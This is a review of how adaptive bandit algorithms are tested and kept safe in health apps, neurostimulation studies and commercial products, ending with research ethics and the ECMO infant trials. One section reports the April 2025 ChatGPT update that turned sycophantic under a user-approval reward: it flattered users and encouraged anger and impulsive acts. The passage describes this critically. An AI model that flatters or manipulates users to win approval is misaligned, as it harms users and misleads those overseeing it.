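*How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App* reports on a trial of Drink Less, an app for people who want to cut down on alcohol. The trial followed 349 users over their first 30 days. Each evening at 8 pm, the app randomly sent a standard notification, a new message or nothing. People opened the app within the hour on about 13% of evenings with a notification and 4% of evenings without one. The researchers detected no significant change in this effect over the month.

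This result counts against the idea that people always tire of messages within a few weeks. However, the app sent nothing on 40% of evenings, so an average user received about 18 notifications in 30 days, compared with 60 in the hypothetical message app. A moderate change could also have gone undetected. And opening an app takes little effort, so people may keep doing it after they have stopped acting on what they read.

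Some of the extra openings would have happened later anyway. Over the 24 hours after 8 pm, people opened the app on about 35% of days with a notification and 28% of days without one. The notification added about 9 percentage points in the first hour but fewer than 7 over the full 24 hours. A bandit that counted only openings within the hour would overestimate the benefit by about a third.

*Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* describes a micro-randomised trial with patients who had high blood pressure. Tailored notifications increased use of the app but did not increase short-term physical activity or reduce salt intake. The researchers suggest that greater engagement may have contributed to the longer-term improvements they observed. If so, an algorithm rewarded for what happens in the next hour could miss this benefit.

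Whether a trial can detect fading depends on what it compares. In *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence*, the protocol for another micro-randomised trial, each participant receives one of three kinds of reminder at every mealtime. The researchers plan to check whether the reminders' effectiveness changes over time, which could indicate habituation. But because all three options are reminders, if people log fewer meals after each kind, they may have tired of either the reminders or logging meals. Including some mealtimes without a reminder, as Drink Less did on some evenings, would help distinguish these explanations.

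The Drink Less and blood pressure results concern engagement and health behaviour, not distress. They provide no direct evidence on whether a message's rate of harm stays constant.

### StageOpt with one patient

StageOpt is designed to expand a region of safe settings in small steps. Sui and colleagues tried it on one patient paralyzed in all four limbs. An array of 32 electrodes stimulated the patient's spinal cord to help them grip. Poor stimulation settings can be painful and may set back rehabilitation.

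The patient completed 564 trials over ten weeks. StageOpt chose which electrodes to use, and the researchers searched a narrow range of frequencies and strengths for each pattern. To learn about benefit, the algorithm needed only a comparison between each pattern and the one before it, but it needed a numerical score for safety.

According to Sui and colleagues, the algorithm never tried an unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials. After about 400 trials, its patterns worked better than the physicians' best choice. At an even pace, 400 trials would take about seven weeks.

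This result is promising, particularly because the patient went through so many trials. But Sui and colleagues do not report who scored safety or how. A pattern could count as safe because the patient felt no pain, because a physician saw no unwanted movement, or because it met some other standard, and different standards would give different limits. The claim that StageOpt found the whole safe region also rests on the physicians' judgement, since nobody could test the patterns outside it without risking harm.

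The comparison with the physicians may favour the algorithm. Sui and colleagues assume that the patient's response to stimulation does not improve over time, although the purpose of rehabilitation is to improve it. If the patient's grip became stronger over the ten weeks, later patterns would look better than earlier ones even if they were no more effective. Testing the physicians' best pattern among the algorithm's patterns, in random order, would have removed this bias.

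### An algorithm that permits doubtful settings

Starting from a few safe settings and expanding slowly becomes impractical when there are very many settings. If each of 16 electrodes can be positive, negative or off, there are about 43 million patterns, and the doctor can combine each one with different current strengths. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2024) proposes an algorithm called HdSafeBO for such problems. In one of its simulations, which had 1,000 variables, StageOpt's predecessor SafeOpt could not expand the safe region at all.

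HdSafeBO uses a much looser safety rule. Suppose a setting is safe if its true safety score is at least zero. From the data so far, the algorithm predicts a score μ with a standard deviation σ, and it permits the setting if

μ + βσ ≥ 0,

where β is a number that the researchers choose. With a positive β, HdSafeBO adds the uncertainty to the prediction, so an optimistic estimate is enough, whereas a cautious algorithm such as StageOpt would subtract it.

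Wei and colleagues prove that this rule can still guarantee a minimum probability of safety, α, provided that

Φ(β) ≤ 1 − α,

where Φ(β) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below β. If β is zero, the rule permits a setting whose predicted score is exactly on the limit, which has a 50% chance of being safe. Any positive β permits settings that are more likely to be unsafe than safe. The optimistic rule is therefore allowed only when the required probability of safety is below one half. For a probability of 95%, β has to be about −1.64 or lower, which makes the rule cautious again.

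Wei and colleagues set β to 2 in their experiments. With this value, the algorithm is only guaranteed to choose settings that each have at least about a 2.3% chance of being safe. For example, it may try a setting with a predicted score of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, which is exactly at that limit. This guarantee is too weak to be a patient's only protection.

The clinical test went much better than that. The patient was paraplegic and had a 16-contact electrode array implanted in the spinal cord. The goal was to activate one muscle group at a time while disturbing the others as little as possible. Therapists first ran 132 trials with settings commonly used in treatment to give the algorithm initial data. Another 504 trials followed over a month. HdSafeBO chose the settings for 441 of them, and a therapist chose the rest. Each stimulation lasted 0.8 seconds. Sensors measured the muscles'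 responses, and the patient and the therapists provided safety scores.

Selectivity, which measures how precisely the stimulation reaches a muscle, improved for seven of the eight target muscle groups. This result does not show whether the patient could stand or walk better. The patient and therapists rated three of HdSafeBO's settings as unsafe. These settings caused large leg movements but no pain or physical damage.

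Three of the 441 settings, or about 0.7%, were unsafe. This low rate is probably due mostly to factors other than the optimistic rule. The researchers restricted the search to electrode combinations consistent with clinical experience, and the algorithm started with data from 132 ordinary treatment settings and searched mainly near the best safe setting found so far. In the simulation with 1,000 variables, which had no clinical experience to narrow the search, about 19% of the tested settings were unsafe.

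Wei and colleagues found similar evidence in another simulation, in which the algorithm controlled a model of a human hand. They varied β from 0 to 16 and performance stayed similar throughout, with safety perhaps slightly worse at higher values. At 16, the optimistic rule permits a setting even if its predicted score is nearly 16 standard deviations below the limit, so it excludes almost nothing. They report more unsafe choices early on when they removed the rule altogether. But if loosening it this far makes so little difference, other parts of the system must be preventing most of the unsafe choices. Wei and colleagues warn that HdSafeBO could make more unsafe decisions on a problem that nobody has explored before.

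### Tuning deep brain stimulation

Deep brain stimulation sends electrical pulses through electrodes implanted in the brain, most often to treat movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. Lampert, Baker and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* that clinicians mostly adjust the settings by hand, using feedback from the patient. Patients therefore already go through trial and error without an algorithm. Louie, Petrucci and colleagues (2021) report in *Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson's disease* that finding good settings can take 50 hours or more. An algorithm that needed fewer trials could save time and reduce patients' exposure to bad settings.

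Louie and colleagues tested Bayesian optimisation on two people with Parkinson's disease. The algorithm adjusted only the frequency of the pulses to minimise stiffness in the forearm. A robotic handle measured the stiffness by turning the patient's hand. On the first visit, the researchers tested frequencies from 10 to 185 hertz in steps of 5, which took about four hours. One patient could not tolerate frequencies above 155 hertz. On the second visit, the researchers tested four fixed frequencies and then eight chosen by the algorithm, which took about two and a half hours.

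The algorithm's results matched those of the longer search. For both patients, stiffness was lowest at the highest frequency they tolerated or the researchers tested, which was 155 hertz for one and 185 hertz for the other.

The patients preferred much lower frequencies. After each test on the second visit, the researchers asked them to consider both symptoms and side effects and say whether the current or the previous setting felt better. From eleven answers per person, the researchers estimated that one patient liked 70 hertz best and the other 89. These frequencies gave about 80% of the greatest reduction in stiffness. Louie and colleagues suggest that higher frequencies may have side effects that the handle could not measure, such as changes in mood or difficulty finding words, some of which only the patient would notice.

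The algorithm did what the researchers had asked, but the reward covered only one symptom. Without a limit on frequency or a clinician to intervene, it would have favoured settings that the patients liked less and that could be intolerable. The message app had a similar problem with a message that was popular but upsetting. With only eleven comparisons per person, the preferred frequencies are rough estimates, but both were far below the setting that minimised stiffness.

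A movement disorder specialist set every frequency, watched for side effects and could stop the stimulation. On the second visit, the algorithm also received the limits the researchers had found on the first. The study therefore did not test whether an algorithm can find a safety limit by itself.

The repair that Dastin-van Rijn and Widge tested on simulated patients assumes that settings at the edge of the permitted range have no benefit. In both patients, however, stiffness fell most at the edge, so the repaired algorithm could have missed the best frequency for reducing it. The settings the patients preferred were well inside the range, so whether the assumption is reasonable depends on which outcome the algorithm is meant to improve.

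Dastin-van Rijn, Sachse and colleagues (2025) have since tested a modified version of the repair on rats, in *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement*. The rats had to switch between two rules to earn food, and the algorithm adjusted the strength of the stimulation to make them respond faster. The researchers changed the statistical model so that it could also detect a best setting at the edge of the range. The algorithm had 775 trials per animal over five sessions. This part of the study used six rats according to the abstract and seven according to the methods section.

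Stimulation at the strength chosen for each rat reduced reaction times in all the animals. The improvement was about the same as with the standard strength of 300 microamps, so personalisation did not clearly beat a good fixed setting. In an earlier group of rats, Dastin-van Rijn and colleagues found that a setting's effect did not depend on the setting before it and disappeared as soon as they switched the stimulation off. The assumption of a fixed response therefore seems reasonable for reaction times in rats over short periods, but these results provide no evidence about slower effects in patients, such as changes in mood.

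### What a few patients can show about rare harm

Small studies can detect common problems. If each of StageOpt's 564 trials had independently had a 1% chance of being unsafe for its patient, the chance of seeing no unsafe trials would have been about 0.3%. Seeing none is therefore good evidence against frequent harm to that patient, under that supervision and by whatever standard the researchers used for safety.

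Zero incidents in 564 trials is weak evidence about rarer harm. If the risk were 0.1% per trial, 564 trials would still pass without an incident 57% of the time. The result establishes only that the risk is below about 0.5%, with 95% confidence. For HdSafeBO, three unsafe settings in 441 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 2%. Both calculations may be too optimistic because the trials were not really independent. An algorithm that stays close to settings it has already tried learns little about the rest of the range.

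Supervision makes the algorithm look safer than it would be alone. Suppose therapists reject nine out of ten dangerous settings that the algorithm proposes. Even if fewer than 0.5% of the delivered settings are dangerous, nearly 5% of the proposed settings could be dangerous. Recording every rejected proposal would help show how much of the safety comes from the algorithm and how much from the therapists.

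Short tests also miss delayed harm. In the HdSafeBO study, each stimulation lasted less than a second, and Louie and colleagues waited only four minutes for each frequency to take effect. A patient at home may keep the same setting for months.

The most serious limitation is that the StageOpt, HdSafeBO and Parkinson's studies involved only four patients in total. Even if none of them suffered a lasting injury, the injury rate among similar patients could still be as high as 53%. More trials on the same four people would not reduce this figure, because one person's tolerance is a poor guide to another's. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of patients would be injured, researchers would need to test 299 patients without an injury. If each of them completed as many trials as the StageOpt patient, clinicians would have to supervise about 169,000 trials.

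## Bandits deployed on real users

The patients in the last section had a clinician nearby who could stop the stimulation, but a phone app acts on people for weeks with nobody watching each decision. Some health researchers who have run bandits this way have published detailed accounts, including what went wrong. One of the best-documented examples is Oralytics, an app that encourages people to brush their teeth.

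### Oralytics: to prompt or not to prompt

Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, describe a trial that ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each participant received an electric toothbrush that recorded their brushing. Twice a day for 70 days, a bandit algorithm decided whether to send each participant a prompt. It made 140 decisions per person, the same number as in the hypothetical message app, and about 11,000 in all.

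The algorithm chose only whether to send a prompt. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) explain in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* that another program picked the content at random from a stock of messages. Some messages were about winning a gift for oneself or for a favourite charity. Others gave feedback on earlier brushing or posed a question and answered it.

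The algorithm based each decision on the time of day, the person's brushing over the past week, the number of prompts they had received that week, and whether they had opened the app the day before. Every Sunday it updated a single model with everybody's data. The researchers pooled the data because 140 decisions provide little information about one person. They had even less data when they designed the algorithm, most of it from an earlier study of 32 people over 28 days, according to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*.

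The reward was seconds of good brushing, minus a penalty for prompting too often. One part of the penalty applied if the algorithm prompted a person who was already brushing well and had received many prompts that week. Another part depended only on the number of recent prompts. The penalty approximates the delayed harm of prompting, since each extra prompt may make people less responsive to later ones. Most of the algorithms in the theory section ignore this effect. The penalty doesn't cap the number of prompts, because enough extra brushing could outweigh it.

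### Limits on the probabilities

With ordinary Thompson sampling, the probability of sending a prompt could approach 100% if the data strongly favoured prompting. Oralytics used a smoother rule and kept the probability between 20% and 80% at every decision.

The reasons for using a smooth rule and limits were statistical. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (Zhang, Closser and colleagues, 2024) proves that standard bandit algorithms can make a trial's results impossible to replicate. In its simple examples, a fixed share of repeated trials would find that a treatment helps and another fixed share that it harms, however many people took part. When an algorithm pools data, a small difference in the early results can change what everybody receives afterwards. A smooth rule reduces this sensitivity, and the limits ensure that researchers get data on both actions in every situation.

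The lower limit makes participants less safe. Even if the algorithm learned that prompts upset somebody, it would still send that person 28 prompts on average over the 70 days. With a message like type E, which causes an adverse reaction in 8% of sends, 28 sends would cause an average of 2.2 reactions per person, and learning could not reduce that number. The upper limit still allows a week in which a person receives a prompt at all 14 decisions, which has about a 4% chance of happening at a probability of 80%.

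Such limits are therefore reasonable only if both actions are acceptable to begin with.

### Fallback rules

The researchers had registered their plan before the trial and wanted to avoid changing the algorithm by hand while it ran. They wrote three rules in advance for technical failures:

- If a phone cannot get a new schedule of prompts, the app follows the last schedule it saved.
- If the algorithm cannot build a schedule properly, it decides each prompt by the equivalent of a coin toss.
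- If data are missing or malformed, the system stores what it has but does not learn from it.

To make the first rule possible, the algorithm planned many weeks ahead every morning. It based that day's decisions on current data, decisions for the next two weeks on partly outdated data, and later decisions on a coin toss.

The trial needed all three rules:

| Date | Fault | Participants | Fallback |
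|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Database unreadable | 1 | Coin toss |
| 16–17 November | Algorithm offline | 23 | Saved schedule |
| 17 November | Database unreadable | 1 | Coin toss |
| 25–30 November | No data on app use | 1 | Stored without learning |
| 15–16 December | No data on app use | 1 | Stored without learning |
| 24–25 January 2024 | Algorithm offline | 24 | Saved schedule |
| 21 February | Database unreadable | 5 | Coin toss |

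If each fault lasted for all the listed days, these faults affected 109 of about 5,500 participant-days, or 2%. The participants still had prompts scheduled. Trella and colleagues argue that the rules were worth the effort because the alternative was improvising during a trial.

A coin toss is a safe default here because both outcomes are harmless. In the message app, choosing at random among the five types would send type E a fifth of the time, so its default should be to send type A or nothing. A system that chooses doses would need a default that a doctor had approved for that patient.

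### What the alarms covered

The researchers also built a monitoring system that sorted faults by severity. A red fault harms participants' experience or the scientific value of the data, for example when the system sends far too many prompts. A yellow fault stops the algorithm from learning or personalising. A green fault only needs documenting so that analysts can allow for it later. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) report in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* that the software emailed the developers when it detected a problem and that staff checked a dashboard every day.

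Some of the most serious faults are missing from the table. Early in the trial, staff noticed that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but the program that passed on its schedules did not wait for all of them and sent some participants blank ones. The team fixed this on the next business day. An engineering fault also caused the data of 7 of the 79 participants (9%) to be saved incorrectly, so the later analysis could not use them.

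In *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) excluded ten participants from a new analysis of the same trial because their devices had gone out of sync with the study's servers and messages had arrived outside the intended 70 days. It isn't clear whether these ten include the seven with unusable data.

Messages sent after a trial ends are a safety problem as well as a data problem, because the person receives an intervention outside the agreed period. The monitoring guidelines list failure to recognise that a participant has finished as one possible cause of a red fault. But the red alerts listed for Oralytics covered only a week with no prompts, a week with a prompt at every decision, and errors in saving data, so they would not catch a few messages sent after day 70.

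The first fallback rule may have contributed. According to the 2024 accounts, each schedule covered the next 70 days, so a phone that lost contact after saving one on day 60 would follow it through day 129. According to the 2026 account, the schedule covered only the participant's remaining decisions, which would rule out this explanation.

The monitoring papers also cover MiWaves, an app to help people aged 18 to 25 use less cannabis. In its 30-day trial, the algorithm made 60 decisions for each of 122 participants. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the software did not pass this change on to the algorithm, so one participant received the decision meant for another. The team fixed the fault within a day.

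This mix-up did little damage because the algorithm was only deciding whether to send a prompt. With drug doses, the same mistake could be dangerous even if each dose was safe for the person it was calculated for. A confidence bound would not prevent it, because a formal guarantee covers the choice of an action but not whether the software delivers it to the right person at the right time.

Neither trial's checks detected an unreasonable number of prompts, which is reassuring only if the alarms worked. According to Trella and colleagues, MiWaves was meant to raise an alert if a person received prompts at more than 80% of a week's 14 decisions, or at fewer than 20%. If every decision had been a fair coin toss, about 1.3% of weeks would have triggered an alert by chance, or about seven alerts in a trial of this size. Chance alerts would be rarer if a person's probabilities differed widely between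 mornings and evenings, but recording none is still surprising. Developers can test such an alarm by feeding it an artificial case that should set it off.

### What the Oralytics researchers learned afterwards

To check their decision to pool data across participants, Trella and colleagues fitted a model to each of the 72 participants with usable data and reran the trial 500 times in simulation. Average brushing time was 69.7 seconds with the pooled algorithm and 69.4 seconds with a separate algorithm for each person. For the participant at the 25th percentile, it was 43.0 seconds with either. They concluded that pooling was worthwhile. The simulations suggest that pooling did no harm on average, but a gain of 0.3 seconds is tiny when dentists recommend brushing for two minutes.

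The researchers also tested whether the algorithm had learned anything real. In some situations, its estimates had moved steadily towards or away from prompting, but chance alone can produce a convincing trend. For each of 16 situations, they simulated the trial with the benefit of prompting in that situation set to zero, then compared the estimates with those from the real trial.

The evidence that prompts helped went well beyond what chance produced in the evening, when the person had averaged about 28 seconds of brushing, had received few prompts that week and had not opened the app the day before. The algorithm also appeared to have learned that prompts did not help in the morning when a person was already brushing for about 100 seconds, had received several prompts and was using the app. But a similar trend for poor brushers in the morning looked just like the simulations in which prompts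 had no benefit, though an operator who watched only the algorithm's estimates would have believed it too.

Timing was a larger problem, and the bandit couldn't fix it because the app scheduled prompts around brushing times that participants had reported before the trial. Gullapalli and colleagues examined 1,808 half-day periods with both a prompt and a brushing session. In 47.6% of them, the person had brushed before the prompt arrived. The prompt couldn't have affected those sessions, but the algorithm still treated them as results of the prompt. This probably made prompting look less effective than it would be with well-timed prompts.

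Trella and colleagues write that the app sent prompts an hour before the reported brushing time, but Gullapalli and colleagues write that it sent them at the reported time.

### The second phase

In 2024 the researchers planned to start a second trial in spring 2025, with a redesigned bandit and a comparison group receiving standard care. The trial began later than planned. One copy of its registry entry, Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, lists a start in January 2026 and completion in September 2027, and another, Veeva's *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*, gives a target of 230 adults.

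The design has changed as well. As Gullapalli and colleagues describe it, the system now sends each prompt with a fixed probability of 50%, which gives an average of one a day. It no longer learns whether to prompt, only when. For each person, it predicts the next brushing time, μ, and the uncertainty of that prediction, σ, and schedules the prompt at

μ − ασ,

where α is a number the researchers set using data from the first trial. The less certain the prediction, the earlier the prompt. Safe-LUCB handles uncertainty about a dose in a similar way, by choosing the cautious end of the range.

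This kind of learning needs no exploration because the toothbrush records when a person brushes even if the app sends no prompt. The system can therefore learn which times are bad for prompts without trying them.

The first results come from 20 participants who had finished by 20 April 2026. With the reported brushing times, 48.8% of the half-days with brushing would have had a session within three hours after the scheduled prompt. With the adaptive times, the figure was 58.8%. An offline test on data from the first trial had predicted a gain of almost the same size, from 42.5% to 52.4%.

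Offline testing worked well here because the log contained the relevant outcome for any prompt time the researchers wanted to try. The gain measured in live use may be slightly too large. The app sent prompts at the adaptive time but not at the reported time, so if a prompt leads someone to brush soon afterwards, that counts only in favor of the adaptive time.

These preliminary results are about timing and don't yet show whether the prompts improve dental health or whether people find them annoying. For one participant with a very irregular routine, the adaptive times did worse than the reported ones in the offline test.

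### A salt-reduction app with slower learning

LowSalt4Life 2, a trial for adults under treatment for high blood pressure, updates its algorithm far less often. The app can send a notification when a participant's phone shows that they have arrived at a grocery store or restaurant (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025, *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm for an app-based mHealth*). The researchers expected two to four such arrivals a week. For the first two months, the app sends a notification on 80% of these occasions. A bandit then takes over for a randomly chosen group.

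The algorithm updates each person's policy only twice, two and four months after they join. By the first update it will have about 16 to 36 decisions from that person. It uses *partial pooling*, which means a person's policy starts close to the average for everyone and becomes more individual as their data accumulate.

The researchers chose this pace of updates partly because each one takes a lot of computing. It also gave the team time to check the algorithm's work. An analyst reviewed a report on every participant at every update, and the team compared the results with a second calculation on its own computers. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that more frequent updates could make this review impossible. But if participants began to react badly to the notifications, the algorithm could take up to two months to respond.

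Monitoring caught a data collection fault caused by software updates, and the team fixed it within days. The team also tested whether the app sent notifications as often as the algorithm intended. For example, when the intended probability was about 70%, the app should have sent a notification about 70% of the time. The observed rate differed significantly from the intended one in three of the probability ranges, which the team considered acceptable. With at most 20 ranges, chance alone would produce about one such difference. This test can reveal software errors, but it doesn't measure whether the notifications do any good.

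The reward is 1 if the person opens the app within 30 minutes and 0 otherwise. The researchers wanted people to choose food with less salt, but they had no practical way to measure this after each visit. Opening the app is an uncertain substitute, since notifications in the earlier trial with blood pressure patients increased app use without reducing salt intake. Gonzalez and colleagues also expect the measure to become less accurate during the trial, because people who have learned to choose low-salt food may no longer need the app. The algorithm would then treat notifications as ineffective for them and send fewer. The team accepted this because fewer messages reduce the burden on participants.

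The paper reports no results for salt intake. In simulations, the algorithm did reasonably well both when everyone responded to notifications the same way and when responses depended strongly on the situation.

### What keeps the health apps safe

The algorithms in Oralytics, MiWaves and LowSalt4Life 2 receive no measurement of harm. They cannot detect that a prompt has distressed someone unless that person brushes less or stops using the app. Their published designs rely on people judging both actions acceptable before the trial, and on monitoring to catch technical faults.

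In the terms of the theory section, the operators put every action in the safe starting set, and the algorithm never leaves it. If their judgement is right, every round is safe, however badly the algorithm learns. This protection is stronger than a statistical guarantee with a 5% chance of failure, and it doesn't assume linearity or smoothness. A clinician can also check it easily by reading the list of messages.

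Restricting a bandit to a fixed list of acceptable actions works only when such a list exists. Nobody can list in advance which stimulation settings a particular patient will tolerate, so Sui and colleagues needed StageOpt, and even then physicians supervised the patient. A fixed list also doesn't determine how often people can receive its messages. Two reminders a day for ten weeks may be harmful even if a single reminder isn't, so the apps use penalties and rough limits on the number of prompts.

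The evidence that these trials were safe is also limited, because nearly all of it comes from the teams that built the systems. Those teams have, however, been unusually open about the systems' faults. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025), for example, uses HeartSteps, Oralytics and MiWaves to illustrate failures as well as successes.

### Learning from customers

Commercial systems have many more users, so their data can reveal small effects that would not show up in a trial of 79 people. Duolingo, the language-learning app, uses a bandit to choose the wording of its daily reminders. Its engineers reported in 2020 that a reminder is less effective when a learner has seen it recently. Their algorithm therefore lowers the score of a recently used wording and gradually restores it over the following days. Compared with the company's previous method, the algorithm increased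 the number of daily users by 0.5% and the retention of new users by 2%.

This is good evidence that novelty matters and that an algorithm can allow for it. However, the algorithm's reward is based on completed lessons, so the results don't show how many people found the reminders unpleasant. The model also assumes that a reminder regains its effect after a break, which may not be true if the message has upset somebody.

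In a 2024 study of a very large short-video platform, Google researchers found a benefit of exploration that short tests miss. In ordinary live tests, exploration often had no measured effect on engagement or reduced it. But showing a new video to a few people helps the system learn who else the video might suit, which can benefit everyone, including users in the comparison group. The researchers therefore gave each group of users its own share of the videos, so that one group's exploration could not help the other. They found that exploration helped more videos find an audience, and they linked a larger pool of such videos to a better long-term experience for users.

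These results are a reason not to restrict exploration everywhere. A limit that appears harmless in a two-week test could make a service worse over a year. But an unwelcome video wastes only a few seconds of most viewers' time, and the experiments measured the value of exploring among videos that the platform already allowed, so they don't support trying actions that might injure or distress people.

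Cursor, a code editor, trains its completion model on live responses from programmers, who accept or ignore the next edit it suggests. In September 2025 the company described a reward that is positive for an accepted suggestion, negative for a rejected one and zero for making no suggestion. The model can therefore learn to make no suggestion when the programmer would probably reject it. Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and that users accepted them 28% more often.

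Here the reward includes a penalty for bothering people, and the less intrusive model also did better commercially. But programmers can accept code with a mistake they haven't noticed. The acceptance rate measures whether a suggestion looked useful at the time, and a security flaw may appear only months later.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to the model behind ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users and could also validate their doubts, encourage their anger or urge them to act impulsively. The company said it had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check.

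OpenAI's offline tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy, and it released the model based on the favourable results.

OpenAI afterwards promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the measurements look good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and to let volunteers try some updates before general release.

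OpenAI trained ChatGPT on feedback it had already collected and released the same model to everyone, so ChatGPT was not a bandit, which would have adjusted its choices after each response. But a bandit's reward can mislead in the same way, because people may give a high rating to an answer that harms them. The simulated users in the study by Williams and colleagues did this, and users of the message app may likewise engage most with type E. A live test that measures only approval will then favour the harmful version, and adding more users will make the wrong result look more certain. To catch the problem, operators have to measure harm separately and give somebody the authority to stop a release that users appear to like.

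## Research ethics and law on experimenting with users and patients

Medical researchers have argued for decades about when they may give someone a treatment partly to learn from the result. One difficulty is that the people treated first bear the risk, while much of the benefit goes to people who come later.

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and lawyer, discusses this mismatch in her chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Consumer Privacy* (Selinger, Polonetsky and Tene, 2018). She doesn't think it makes research wrong, but the rules for academic research address it by requiring that the risks be reasonable in relation to the expected benefits. Subjects must also normally give informed consent, so that those who take a risk for strangers at least do so knowingly.

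Online experiments rarely meet the second demand. According to the chapter, a user of the search engine Bing was in about fifteen experiments on any given day in 2013, too many to read and sign a consent form for each.

In *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016), Bird, Barocas and colleagues apply three principles of research ethics to systems that experiment autonomously: protect users' autonomy, minimise their risk and distribute the risk fairly. They consider the matter urgent because companies were already trying such systems on a massive scale and large populations depend on some of the services involved, such as transport and healthcare.

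The principle of fair distribution is easy to overlook when using a bandit. A UCB algorithm that takes people's characteristics into account explores most where it has the least data, so people with uncommon characteristics can receive more than their share of experimental actions. Unlike patients treated once, returning users may later benefit from what the app learned by experimenting on them, if they are still using it.

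### Equipoise

*Equipoise* is genuine uncertainty about which of two treatments is better. While it lasts, a doctor who assigns treatments by coin toss isn't knowingly giving anyone the worse one. But individual doctors often have a hunch. *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989) describes a looser standard by the ethicist Benjamin Freedman, called *clinical equipoise*. It requires only that the expert community has not reached a consensus.

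*Towards Regulatory-Confirmed Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2025) adds a second condition, that the trial's design must be able to resolve the uncertainty. Bandits can have trouble meeting this condition because common statistical tests become invalid without correction when earlier results influence who gets which treatment (*A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery*, 2026). Patients might then take a risk for an unreliable result.

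Bandits also make the first condition harder to meet. When the data give a treatment only a 10% chance of being the better one, Thompson sampling still gives it to 10% of patients. One can see this as kinder than giving it to 50%, but those 10% still get the treatment that is probably worse. Ware reports that some statisticians would instead keep the odds constant for as long as randomising is ethical at all. They consider merely making the worse treatment less likely an insufficient response to strong evidence.

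### One infant on the older treatment

Doctors faced this problem with newborns whose lungs were failing. The conventional treatment was a ventilator and drugs. The new one was *extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (ECMO), in which a machine takes blood out of the body, adds oxygen and pumps it back. By the early 1980s several hospitals had reported that most infants treated with ECMO survived, but these reports had no comparison groups.

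In *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (1985), Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues wanted a randomised trial at the University of Michigan but were reluctant to withhold a possibly lifesaving treatment from half the infants. They selected infants they judged at least 80% likely to die, and assigned them by a rule called *randomised play-the-winner*.

The rule works like drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. For each infant, the statistician draws a ball to choose the treatment, then puts the ball back. If the infant survives, the urn gains a ball for the same treatment, and if the infant dies, the urn gains one for the other treatment. The first infant received ECMO and survived, which made the odds 2 to 1 in favour of ECMO. The second received conventional treatment and died, which raised the odds to 3 to 1. The next eight all received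 ECMO and survived. Randomisation then stopped, as planned, because the urn had gained ten ECMO balls. Two more infants received ECMO and also survived.

Only one of the 12 infants received the treatment that looked worse, which was not unusual under the assignment rule. If ECMO always worked and conventional treatment always failed, the rule would assign an average of two of the first ten infants to conventional treatment, compared with five under an even split, and would have a 36% chance of assigning one or none.

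Bartlett and colleagues concluded that the study "proves" that ECMO improves survival. Critics disagreed, mainly because only one infant had received conventional treatment, and that infant was the most severely ill in the study. If one of the 12 infants was going to die whatever the treatment, there was a 1 in 12 chance that it would be the one treated conventionally. A more exact calculation, which allows for the urn, puts the probability of a result this favourable to ECMO at 5.1%. Another hospital had meanwhile reported that all 15 of its infants with a similar condition survived with a modified form of ventilation.

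Bartlett and colleagues relied on past experience to fill the gap. They wrote that more than 90% of infants who met their criteria had died in their unit before it used ECMO, but they did not publish the data on those infants. They also admitted that starting with two or three pairs of balls would have been better. With three pairs, the rule would have put about three of the first ten infants on conventional treatment instead of two. If the doctors were right about the death rate, one more infant would probably have died for a small improvement in the evidence.

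The measure of success was also incomplete. All 11 ECMO infants left hospital alive, but three died later, one at 18 months, after a brain haemorrhage during ECMO. A rule that adjusts after each outcome needs outcomes that arrive quickly, so it can't account for harm that appears a year later.

### Why a second trial followed

Ware and his colleagues at two Harvard hospitals decided that the Michigan data did not justify routine use of ECMO. Of 13 infants with the severe form of the condition treated there in 1982 and 1983, 11 had died. They expected ECMO to do better but worried about its dangers, especially brain haemorrhage.

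Their trial, which began in 1986, randomised infants evenly until four had died on one of the treatments. After that, every infant would receive the other treatment. This design limits harm directly, and the number of infants exposed to a treatment before the switch depends on its death rate. At a death rate of 80%, the fourth death comes after five infants on average, and at 40% it comes after ten.

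| Trial | Conventional treatment | ECMO |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 1 infant, 1 died | 11 infants, none died in hospital |
| Harvard, randomised phase | 10 infants, 4 died | 9 infants, none died |
| Harvard, ECMO only | none | 20 infants, 1 died |

Ware concluded that ECMO increases survival. If the ten infants on conventional treatment had died at the same rate as those on ECMO, about 1 in 29, probably at most one would have died.

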